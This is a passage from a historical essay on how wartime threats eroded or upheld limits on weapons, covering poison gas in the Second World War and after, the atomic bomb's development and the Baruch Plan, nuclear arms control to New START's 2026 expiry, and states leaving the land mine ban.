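Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for seven weeks, sided with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that there was no need to wait for the Germans to use gas, since they would certainly use it if they thought it would help them. The air force equipped squadrons with spray tanks, and a list headed *Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom* assigns 50 containers to each of five airfields for use if the Germans landed.

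By the autumn Churchill sounded more cautious. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his instruction of 28 September that "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". But he was discussing attacks on German civilians, so it is unclear whether he had also given up the idea of gassing the beaches first. Because Germany never invaded, he never had to choose, and Britain's conduct in 1940 is poor evidence that the limit would have held. Churchill's minute of 30 June is fairly good evidence that he would have abandoned it.

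### Churchill's minute of July 1944

Churchill considered using gas again on 6 July 1944, a month after the Allies landed in Normandy. By then, German V-1 flying bombs had killed about 2,700 people in Britain. In a minute to the chiefs of staff, he asked for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He said he would use it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality. Everyone had used gas in the previous war without complaint from the churches, he argued, and the bombing of cities, forbidden then, was now routine.

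The chiefs took the request seriously. They considered dropping phosgene, which damages the lungs, on 20 German cities, or mustard gas on 60. They then advised against it, for several reasons:

- Gas would take bombers away from attacks that were working, and would probably not be decisive.
- It could slow the Allied advance through France and turn French civilians against the Allies.
- Germany would reply at once, with London as its main target, and might mistreat Allied prisoners.
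- The German police state could control a gassed population, but the British public might resent suffering that its own government could have avoided.

Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not make head against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, argues that the parsons had nothing to do with it and that the restraint came entirely from fear of retaliation. He is right that the report left out moral arguments, but Churchill had ordered it to be written that way, so the omission is little evidence of what its writers felt. Schmidt suggests, only as a possible scenario, that the chiefs exaggerated how ready Britain was for gas warfare while advising against it, because they wanted to keep gas out of the war.

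Britain was winning by July 1944, and neither of the conditions Churchill had set was met. This makes the case a weaker test of the limit than a German landing in 1940 would have been.

### The Pacific islands

In the United States, the pressure to use gas came from the army. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in June 1943 that the country would never use it first. That December, after American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days in the battle for the island of Tarawa, Major General William Porter, who ran the army's Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas against Japan. He argued that it would save American lives and that Japan could not retaliate because it had lost control of the air. American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) reports that Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, turned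 him down because Germany might then use gas against the coming landings in France.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that objection. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Japanese troops who were fighting to the death in caves. He called it no less humane than flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas of any kind on Japan itself. The Operations Division conceded in a paper that using gas would weaken the moral restraint on it, but said this made no practical difference because an enemy would use gas on the United States on the first day of any future war. The planners were arguing that a rival would create the danger anyway, but they gave no evidence about who that rival would be.

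Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, was the only top military adviser to object. In 1944 he had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate every Christian ethic he had heard of, and in June 1945 he reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's pledge. The pledge mattered because President Harry Truman would have had to break it publicly or invent a Japanese gas attack as an excuse, and according to an army report, a faked incident would probably not stay secret. Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman, and the war ended in August.

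The limit was weakening by then. National WWII Museum figures show that the share of Americans who disapproved of gassing Japan fell from 75 percent in September 1944 to 54 percent in June 1945. Truman might have given way if the war had lasted into the winter, according to American Heritage. The United States was not in danger of defeat, but the prospect of heavy casualties was enough to persuade its most senior general to support using gas.

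### Germany's nerve agents

Germany's decision to withhold gas is the hardest to explain, because it had the deadliest gas and was losing. Its chemists had discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. These nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles, so victims suffocate, and a drop on the skin can kill. By 1945 Germany had about 12,000 tons of tabun. The Allies had nothing like it and hardly knew it existed.

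Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that associates of the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the party leader Robert Ley were discussing the use of nerve agents late in the war. He said that sensible army officers considered the idea insane because the Allies controlled the air and would retaliate against German cities. Speer was on trial for his life and wanted to appear sensible, but the officers' reasoning is plausible. *Pressing at the Limits* records that Churchill had publicly threatened in May 1942 to retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union.

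Germany was deterred partly by a mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents. Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm that made tabun, warned Hitler in 1943 that they probably did. Iddon recounts this in *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, along with another explanation from Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, who said after the war that the army could not risk its horses. The army depended on them to move supplies and had no good gas mask for them. Legro (2000) adds in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that early victories with conventional weapons and a shortage of raw materials had already made gas a low priority.

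Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint in 1943 and 1944 better than in the last weeks of the war, when its cities were in ruins and its leaders had little left to protect. In April 1945 British intelligence judged that Germany was unwilling to start gas warfare, but warned that Hitler might order it recklessly at the end. He never gave that order, and Germany may no longer have been able to mount a large gas attack, because the Red Army had captured the tabun factory and German transport was breaking down. Some writers credit Hitler's experience of being gassed in 1918, though it is hard to believe this gave him a moral objection to gas, since his government was murdering Jews in gas chambers throughout these years.

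### Enemies who could not reply

Armies used poison gas shortly before and during the Second World War against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, but its aircraft dropped mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. Italy's survival was not at stake, so this was not a case of an acute threat overriding caution.

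Japan, which had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Roosevelt warned in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate if Japan continued, but he treated later reports as the work of local commanders and did nothing. Historians have since found orders from Tokyo authorising the use of gas. Japan made only about 7,500 tons of chemical agents, compared with 135,000 tons in the United States, and it did not start gas warfare against American forces.

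Both conditions held for Iraq, which was under acute threat from an enemy that could not retaliate on the same scale. It had invaded Iran in 1980, but by 1982 Iranian troops were attacking across the border in large numbers. Iraq used mustard gas against them from 1983, and in 1984 it became the first country to use a nerve agent in battle. United Nations investigators confirmed both that year. Iraq was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but the Security Council only condemned the attacks, and Western and Soviet support for Iraq continued. The gas attacks injured tens of thousands of Iranians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people. Gas helped Iraq win back territory in the final months of the war, which ended that August with Iraq undefeated. Other governments could reasonably conclude that gas worked and had few consequences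 for the user.

### Getting rid of the stocks

The protocol and the weapons both survived the Second World War. The Allies found Germany's nerve agents in 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union later made tens of thousands of tons of their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, was the first global treaty to ban possession of such weapons as well as their use. Its members may never use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and they cannot add reservations. They must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

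Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles of about 72,000 tons of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Japan is still digging up and destroying chemical shells that its army abandoned in China before 1945. Nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make these weapons, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not joined the convention.

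A country's declaration of its chemical weapons can also be false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, blamed the Syrian air force for several later attacks with sarin and chlorine, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme.

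In Ukraine the evidence mostly concerns weaker agents. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. It did not say who was responsible. The United States had accused Russia in May 2024 of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russia's use was increasing. Russia denies the accusations. According to Ukrainian accounts, Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to force soldiers into the open, where ordinary weapons can kill them. Ukraine has no chemical stockpile to retaliate with.

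## The atomic bomb and the scientists who feared it, 1939–1949

Industry was already making chlorine in bulk when the German army turned it into a weapon in 1915. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was only an idea at the start of 1939, and the few physicists who understood it could still try to keep it secret.

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split (fission), releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If two of the neutrons from each split go on to split other nuclei, the number of splits doubles with each round. About 80 rounds, taking less than a millionth of a second, would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

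Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", because the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Fission turned out to be that process, and when Szilard heard about it in New York in January 1939, he began asking other physicists not to publish.

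### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

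By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted Fermi, so he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. A rival group in Washington and prominent British physicists promised to cooperate.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had meanwhile published its own discovery that fission releases neutrons, but not yet how many, and a chain reaction can grow only if there are enough. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask for a delay. Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that a rival would publish first and his team would lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that a pact would hold because, as far as he knew, only two refugees backed it. A muddled news report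 had persuaded him that the Americans were already giving the secret away. His team expected a bomb to need tons of uranium and many years of work, so the danger did not seem close.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries soon began official research. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to succeeding, but it is doubtful that success would have gained much time. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. German physicists would probably have worked it out within months.

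In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which withheld the sensitive ones. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that the country was now almost on a war footing. In this case the threat of war made scientists more cautious, because it led them to give up their custom of publishing openly.

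Szilard had also persuaded colleagues to withhold the findings that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them, and that a reactor could make plutonium, a new element that would work in a bomb. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard as an example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). One reason for doubt, which Ord mentions, is that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for carbon and the Germans apparently never noticed.

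Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. The physicists who set up the screening thought it would be temporary, but the army took over the system during the war, and many details of the bomb are still secret.

### Asking for a bomb

Szilard also wanted the American government to take an interest, so he helped Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and that the son of a senior German official worked at an institute that was repeating American experiments. The letter asked for money for experiments and attention to the supply of uranium ore, but it did not ask the president to build a bomb.

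Roosevelt responded to this letter by setting up a small committee that paid for research, but the push for a bomb came from Britain. Popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein disagrees, and thinks a similar committee would have appeared without it. Ord's figures support his view that the early work was small. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before the autumn of 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

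In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The true figure was much larger, but still kilograms rather than tons. They wrote to the British government that the explosion would destroy the centre of a big city and that the wind would carry deadly radioactivity for miles. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) concluded that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

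They nevertheless urged the government to start production as soon as possible. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best defence was the threat to reply with another. They had no information that Germany was building one, but they knew that the underlying physics was in print. When asked later why he had not dropped the idea without telling anyone, Frisch said that Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably thought of it too.

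The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is one of the clearest examples of a wartime threat overriding caution, because it contains both the fear of the bomb and the reason for setting that fear aside, and it was written before anyone had decided to build one. Its argument supported only a weapon that Britain would hold in reserve, but Frisch and Peierls had no way to bind later governments to that purpose.

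A British committee reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. The head of the American uranium committee locked the report away, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence helped to convince Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Bush pushed the programme into production in late 1942. He expected it to cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

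### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists to study bomb design. Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth, and wondered whether it might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans raised the same worry.

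The fire could spread only if fusion added energy to the hot air faster than radiation carried it away, so the physicists had to compare the two rates to settle the question. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that Teller had underestimated how much energy the air would lose, and the group continued its work.

Teller set out the calculation in full with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first three bombs had exploded. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than seemed likely. Even so, the energy lost was always greater than the energy gained. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit that fusion produced. No bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume to that temperature. At such temperatures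 electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which widened the margin. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected the figure and said the physicists had shown ignition of the atmosphere to be impossible, not merely unlikely. There is no good evidence that anyone agreed on an acceptable risk at the time.

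About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. Counting people not yet born would make the figure far larger.

Ord mainly questions whether such a small number could mean anything. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists who checked the danger wanted the bomb to work. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as American scientists had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. If a calculation has a 1% chance of a serious error, and one such error in a thousand conceals a real catastrophe, the risk from such errors alone is ten in a million, which is above Compton's supposed limit. Ord suggests that the project should have appointed one team to argue against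 going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German programme, could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

### Germany gives up

Germany began official research in 1939, before any other country, and by the spring of 1942 Heisenberg's group had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. But the army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues met Speer and asked for little money, and Speer concluded that they could not deliver a weapon soon. Work on reactors continued on a small scale, but Germany never tried to build the huge factories that a bomb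 required.

The Allies did not know this. By the middle of 1943, some of the leading American physicists feared that Germany might poison food supplies with radioactive material, so they began studying how to do it themselves. They compared substances by how easily a reactor could make them and how readily the body absorbed them. They dropped the idea when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

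Ord finds it odd that the Allies spied so little on the German project, given that they were willing to sabotage its heavy water. In November 1944, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son mentioned in Einstein's letter, in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read them and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The Germans were little nearer a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

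The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940, when German physics was strong and nobody outside Germany knew how its bomb programme was progressing. Ord thinks racing was a sensible way to keep Hitler from being the only person with a bomb. He also thinks it probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, because signs of the American work encouraged the Germans. If they had known how large the American project was, they would very likely have expanded their own. The fear was weaker by 1944, and by the end of that year the leaders of the American project had good evidence that Germany was not a nuclear threat.

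### Why the Allies went on

In March 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves also said that backing out would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. His record of the meeting appears in Byers (2002), *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*.

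Japan had long been the likely target. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Byers reports that historians have found no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. Yet many of the scientists working under the committee believed they were racing Germany.

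For some officials, the Soviet Union was another reason to build the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalls Groves saying over dinner there in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

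The money spent on the bomb also created pressure to use it. Szilard met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, in the spring of 1945, and recalled him saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Szilard disliked Byrnes, but the account is believable, since Byrnes had warned Roosevelt that March that a failed project would face relentless investigation. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb, because the money was gone whether or not anyone used the weapon.

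Secrecy made all this harder to challenge. In 1941 Bush had told the scientists to leave policy alone, and the army later ordered those in Chicago to discuss it only in groups of two or three. The scientists at Los Alamos were also too busy to think about it. Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, admitted with regret near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

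By 1945 Japan was losing the war and could not build an atomic bomb, so it was not an acute threat to the United States. But the war was still killing people every day, and military planners expected terrible losses in an invasion of Japan due to begin on 1 November. These were serious reasons to want a quick end to the war, but they were different from the fear of a German bomb that had persuaded Frisch, Peierls and Einstein to act. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

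### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat asked to leave as soon as he learned, in late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was made up, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence anyone else. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

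Rotblat later described why others had stayed on the project. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, and these scientists wanted to see whether the theory worked before debating what to do with the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its use after that. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He wrote that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide. This is one man's impression, and he had reason to think well of his own choice to leave in 1944. But he also wrote that "our concepts of morality seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts," and that he might join such a project again if the same danger arose.

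### The Chicago scientists object

The University of Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work by 1945, so its scientists had time to think about the future. James Franck, a Nobel Prize winner and refugee from Germany, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and wrote *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

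The committee's argument held whether or not other countries would agree to control the bomb. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If not, an arms race would begin as soon as America revealed the weapon, so America should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible and build up its lead. The committee thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome that lead, which was about right for the Soviet Union.

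Franck's committee also answered the argument that leaving the bomb unused would waste the money spent on it. It said Americans had paid for large stocks of poison gas and did not want to use them, so they would understand that a government might prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency. The comparison was apt, though public opposition to gassing Japan was weakening that summer.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton attached a note saying that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save or the value of showing the world what it could do. Byers points out that the report discussed both. A committee chaired by Stimson had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

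That committee asked four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, whether a demonstration could end the war. On 16 June they replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They did not believe a technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. A failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to fight on, and there were very few bombs to spare. These were real difficulties, though four days was a short time to judge them.

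In July, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, asked 150 of its scientists what they would do. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these answers to Compton:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way ends the war soonest with fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
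| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Only 13 percent wanted to rule out using the bomb in the war, but 72 percent wanted to show it to Japan and offer another chance to surrender before using it fully. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan," could mean an attack on a naval base or an explosion over empty land.

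In a petition dated 17 July, Szilard and 69 others also asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Szilard later said that the demonstration had not been the real issue, since threatening violence to force a surrender was little better than using it. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

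The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 70,000 people at once and, by Ord's figures, 140,000 within five months. A second bomb hit Nagasaki on 9 August, the day the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, and Japan announced its surrender six days later. In 1946 an official American survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, but historians still dispute this.

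### Norbert Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on a different weapon during the war. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying aircraft, so a gunner must aim at where the aircraft will be. From 1940 Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a machine to predict this position automatically. It treated the aircraft's recent path as a signal mixed with random errors, and calculated the future position that minimized the average squared prediction error. The machine did little better than simpler ones in tests, and the project ended in 1943, but the mathematics proved useful for many kinds of automatic control.

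After the war, a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of his wartime report. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that Hiroshima had shown that giving scientific information to the military was not necessarily innocent. He argued that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and said he would not publish work that might help people he considered irresponsible militarists.

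Wiener had helped when Germany was bombing British cities, and stopped when that danger had passed. He had apparently restored a limit on his own work, although there is little sign that he feared automatic weapons in 1940, so he may simply have changed his mind. He could not take back what he had already told the army, and in 1949 he published the prediction theory itself as a book that anyone could read.

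### The Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried to prevent an arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about it and begin planning joint control. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret. Soviet spies were already sending Moscow details of the project. Ord therefore thinks the Allies would have given up little by following Bohr's plan, though they could not have known that at the time.

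Bush made a similar case to Truman in September 1945. He addressed the objection that sharing knowledge would mean giving up the gun on America's hip during difficult negotiations. "Actually there is no powder in the gun", he replied, because the United States could not in practice draw it.

In March 1946 an American panel led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The panel did not trust inspectors to catch cheating by governments that ran their own nuclear plants, since the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. If a government seized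 a plant, the seizure would warn the others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Williams (2005) quotes his opening words on 14 June 1946, when he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch kept most of the earlier plan but added penalties that no country could veto. His plan was to work in stages:

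1. Countries would agree on a treaty, and the new authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The authority would take control of those materials and of the plants that could make bomb fuel. It would license safer activities and send inspectors into every member country.
3. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect it.
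4. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its remaining secrets.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then discuss control. The Soviet Union objected that the American plan would open its territory and economy to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. It also objected to losing its veto in a body where America's friends had a comfortable majority. The United States replied that a ban without inspection would leave it disarmed and unable to detect cheating. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll that July made agreement harder.

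Baruch pressed for a vote before several countries left the commission at the end of the year. On 30 December 1946, the commission approved his report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor in Moscow.

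The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The test soon led Washington to override caution again. In October 1949 a panel of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which some members called a weapon of genocide. Truman approved the programme in January 1950, largely because the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb too.

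In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years that secrecy may do harm and that governments tend to muddle through instead of following a grand strategy. They also find that a frightening new technology can win broad support for radical proposals, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". American support for Baruch's plan fits that description, since supporters could endorse it without giving up a single bomb for years. But a more generous offer might have failed as well. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to stop while America knew how to make one.

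### The arsenals since 1949

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, even though the United States considered it when Chinese troops drove its army back in Korea in the winter of 1950. The limit on use has lasted much better than the attempts to limit possession. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, held by nine countries. Russia and the United States have nearly nine-tenths of these, and both have kept the factories, designs and trained people needed to make more.

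The last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals was New START, which took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers, but did not limit warheads in storage or on shorter-range weapons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

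New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed no agreement, and President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither side had any right to inspect the other's weapons.

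## The land mine ban and the states that left it, 1997–2026

On 20 February 2026, Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel land mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland had left over the previous two months. The treaty has no end date, unlike New START, which had expired fifteen days before Poland left, so the five countries chose to give up a limit they had kept for years. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines to comply with it. The five feared a future attack by Russia, which had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but none of them was under attack when it left.

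### What sets off a land mine

A typical blast mine fits in one hand and has explosive under a pressure plate. A footstep on the plate releases a spring-loaded pin, which hits a detonator and sets off the charge. The explosion often destroys the foot or lower leg. Other mines have a tripwire and throw out metal fragments. A bounding mine jumps to about waist height before exploding, so its fragments hit people all around it. Polish engineers have recently developed both tripwire and bounding mines, according to *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (Spider's Web, 2026).

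A land mine, like a contact mine at sea, is an autonomous weapon in a broad sense. A farmer or a child can set it off as easily as a soldier, and it can stay armed for decades after a war, when almost everyone who walks past is a civilian.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Members may use a Claymore, a curved charge that fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier watches the target and presses a trigger, but not if a tripwire fires it. The explosion is the same in both cases, so the ban depends on whether a person decides on each attack. But the convention does not ban autonomy in general. It allows anti-tank mines, which also go off without an operator, because a person's weight is not meant to trigger them.

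### The ban and its results

Armies and rebel groups laid millions of mines in Cambodia, Angola, Afghanistan and Mozambique in the 1970s and 1980s. By the mid-1990s, the usual but very rough estimate was that mines killed or injured 2,000 people a month, mostly civilians. As with sea mines in 1907, the harm was already happening and did not have to be forecast. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded in 1992, and the ICRC pressed for a treaty. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome.

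In December 1997, 122 states signed the convention in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Members have five main duties:

- They may never use, make, acquire, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, except for a few kept for training.
- They must destroy their stocks within four years.
- They must clear mined land under their control within ten years, though they can ask for more time.
- Those able to do so must help mine victims.
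- They must report on their progress every year.

The convention allows no reservations and binds its members even against an enemy that uses mines, which makes it stricter than the Geneva Protocol on gas. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so Russia's neighbours had accepted a limit that Russia had not.

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that 94 treaty members had finished destroying their stocks by late 2025. Altogether, members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though some of that fall was due to the end of several wars rather than the treaty.

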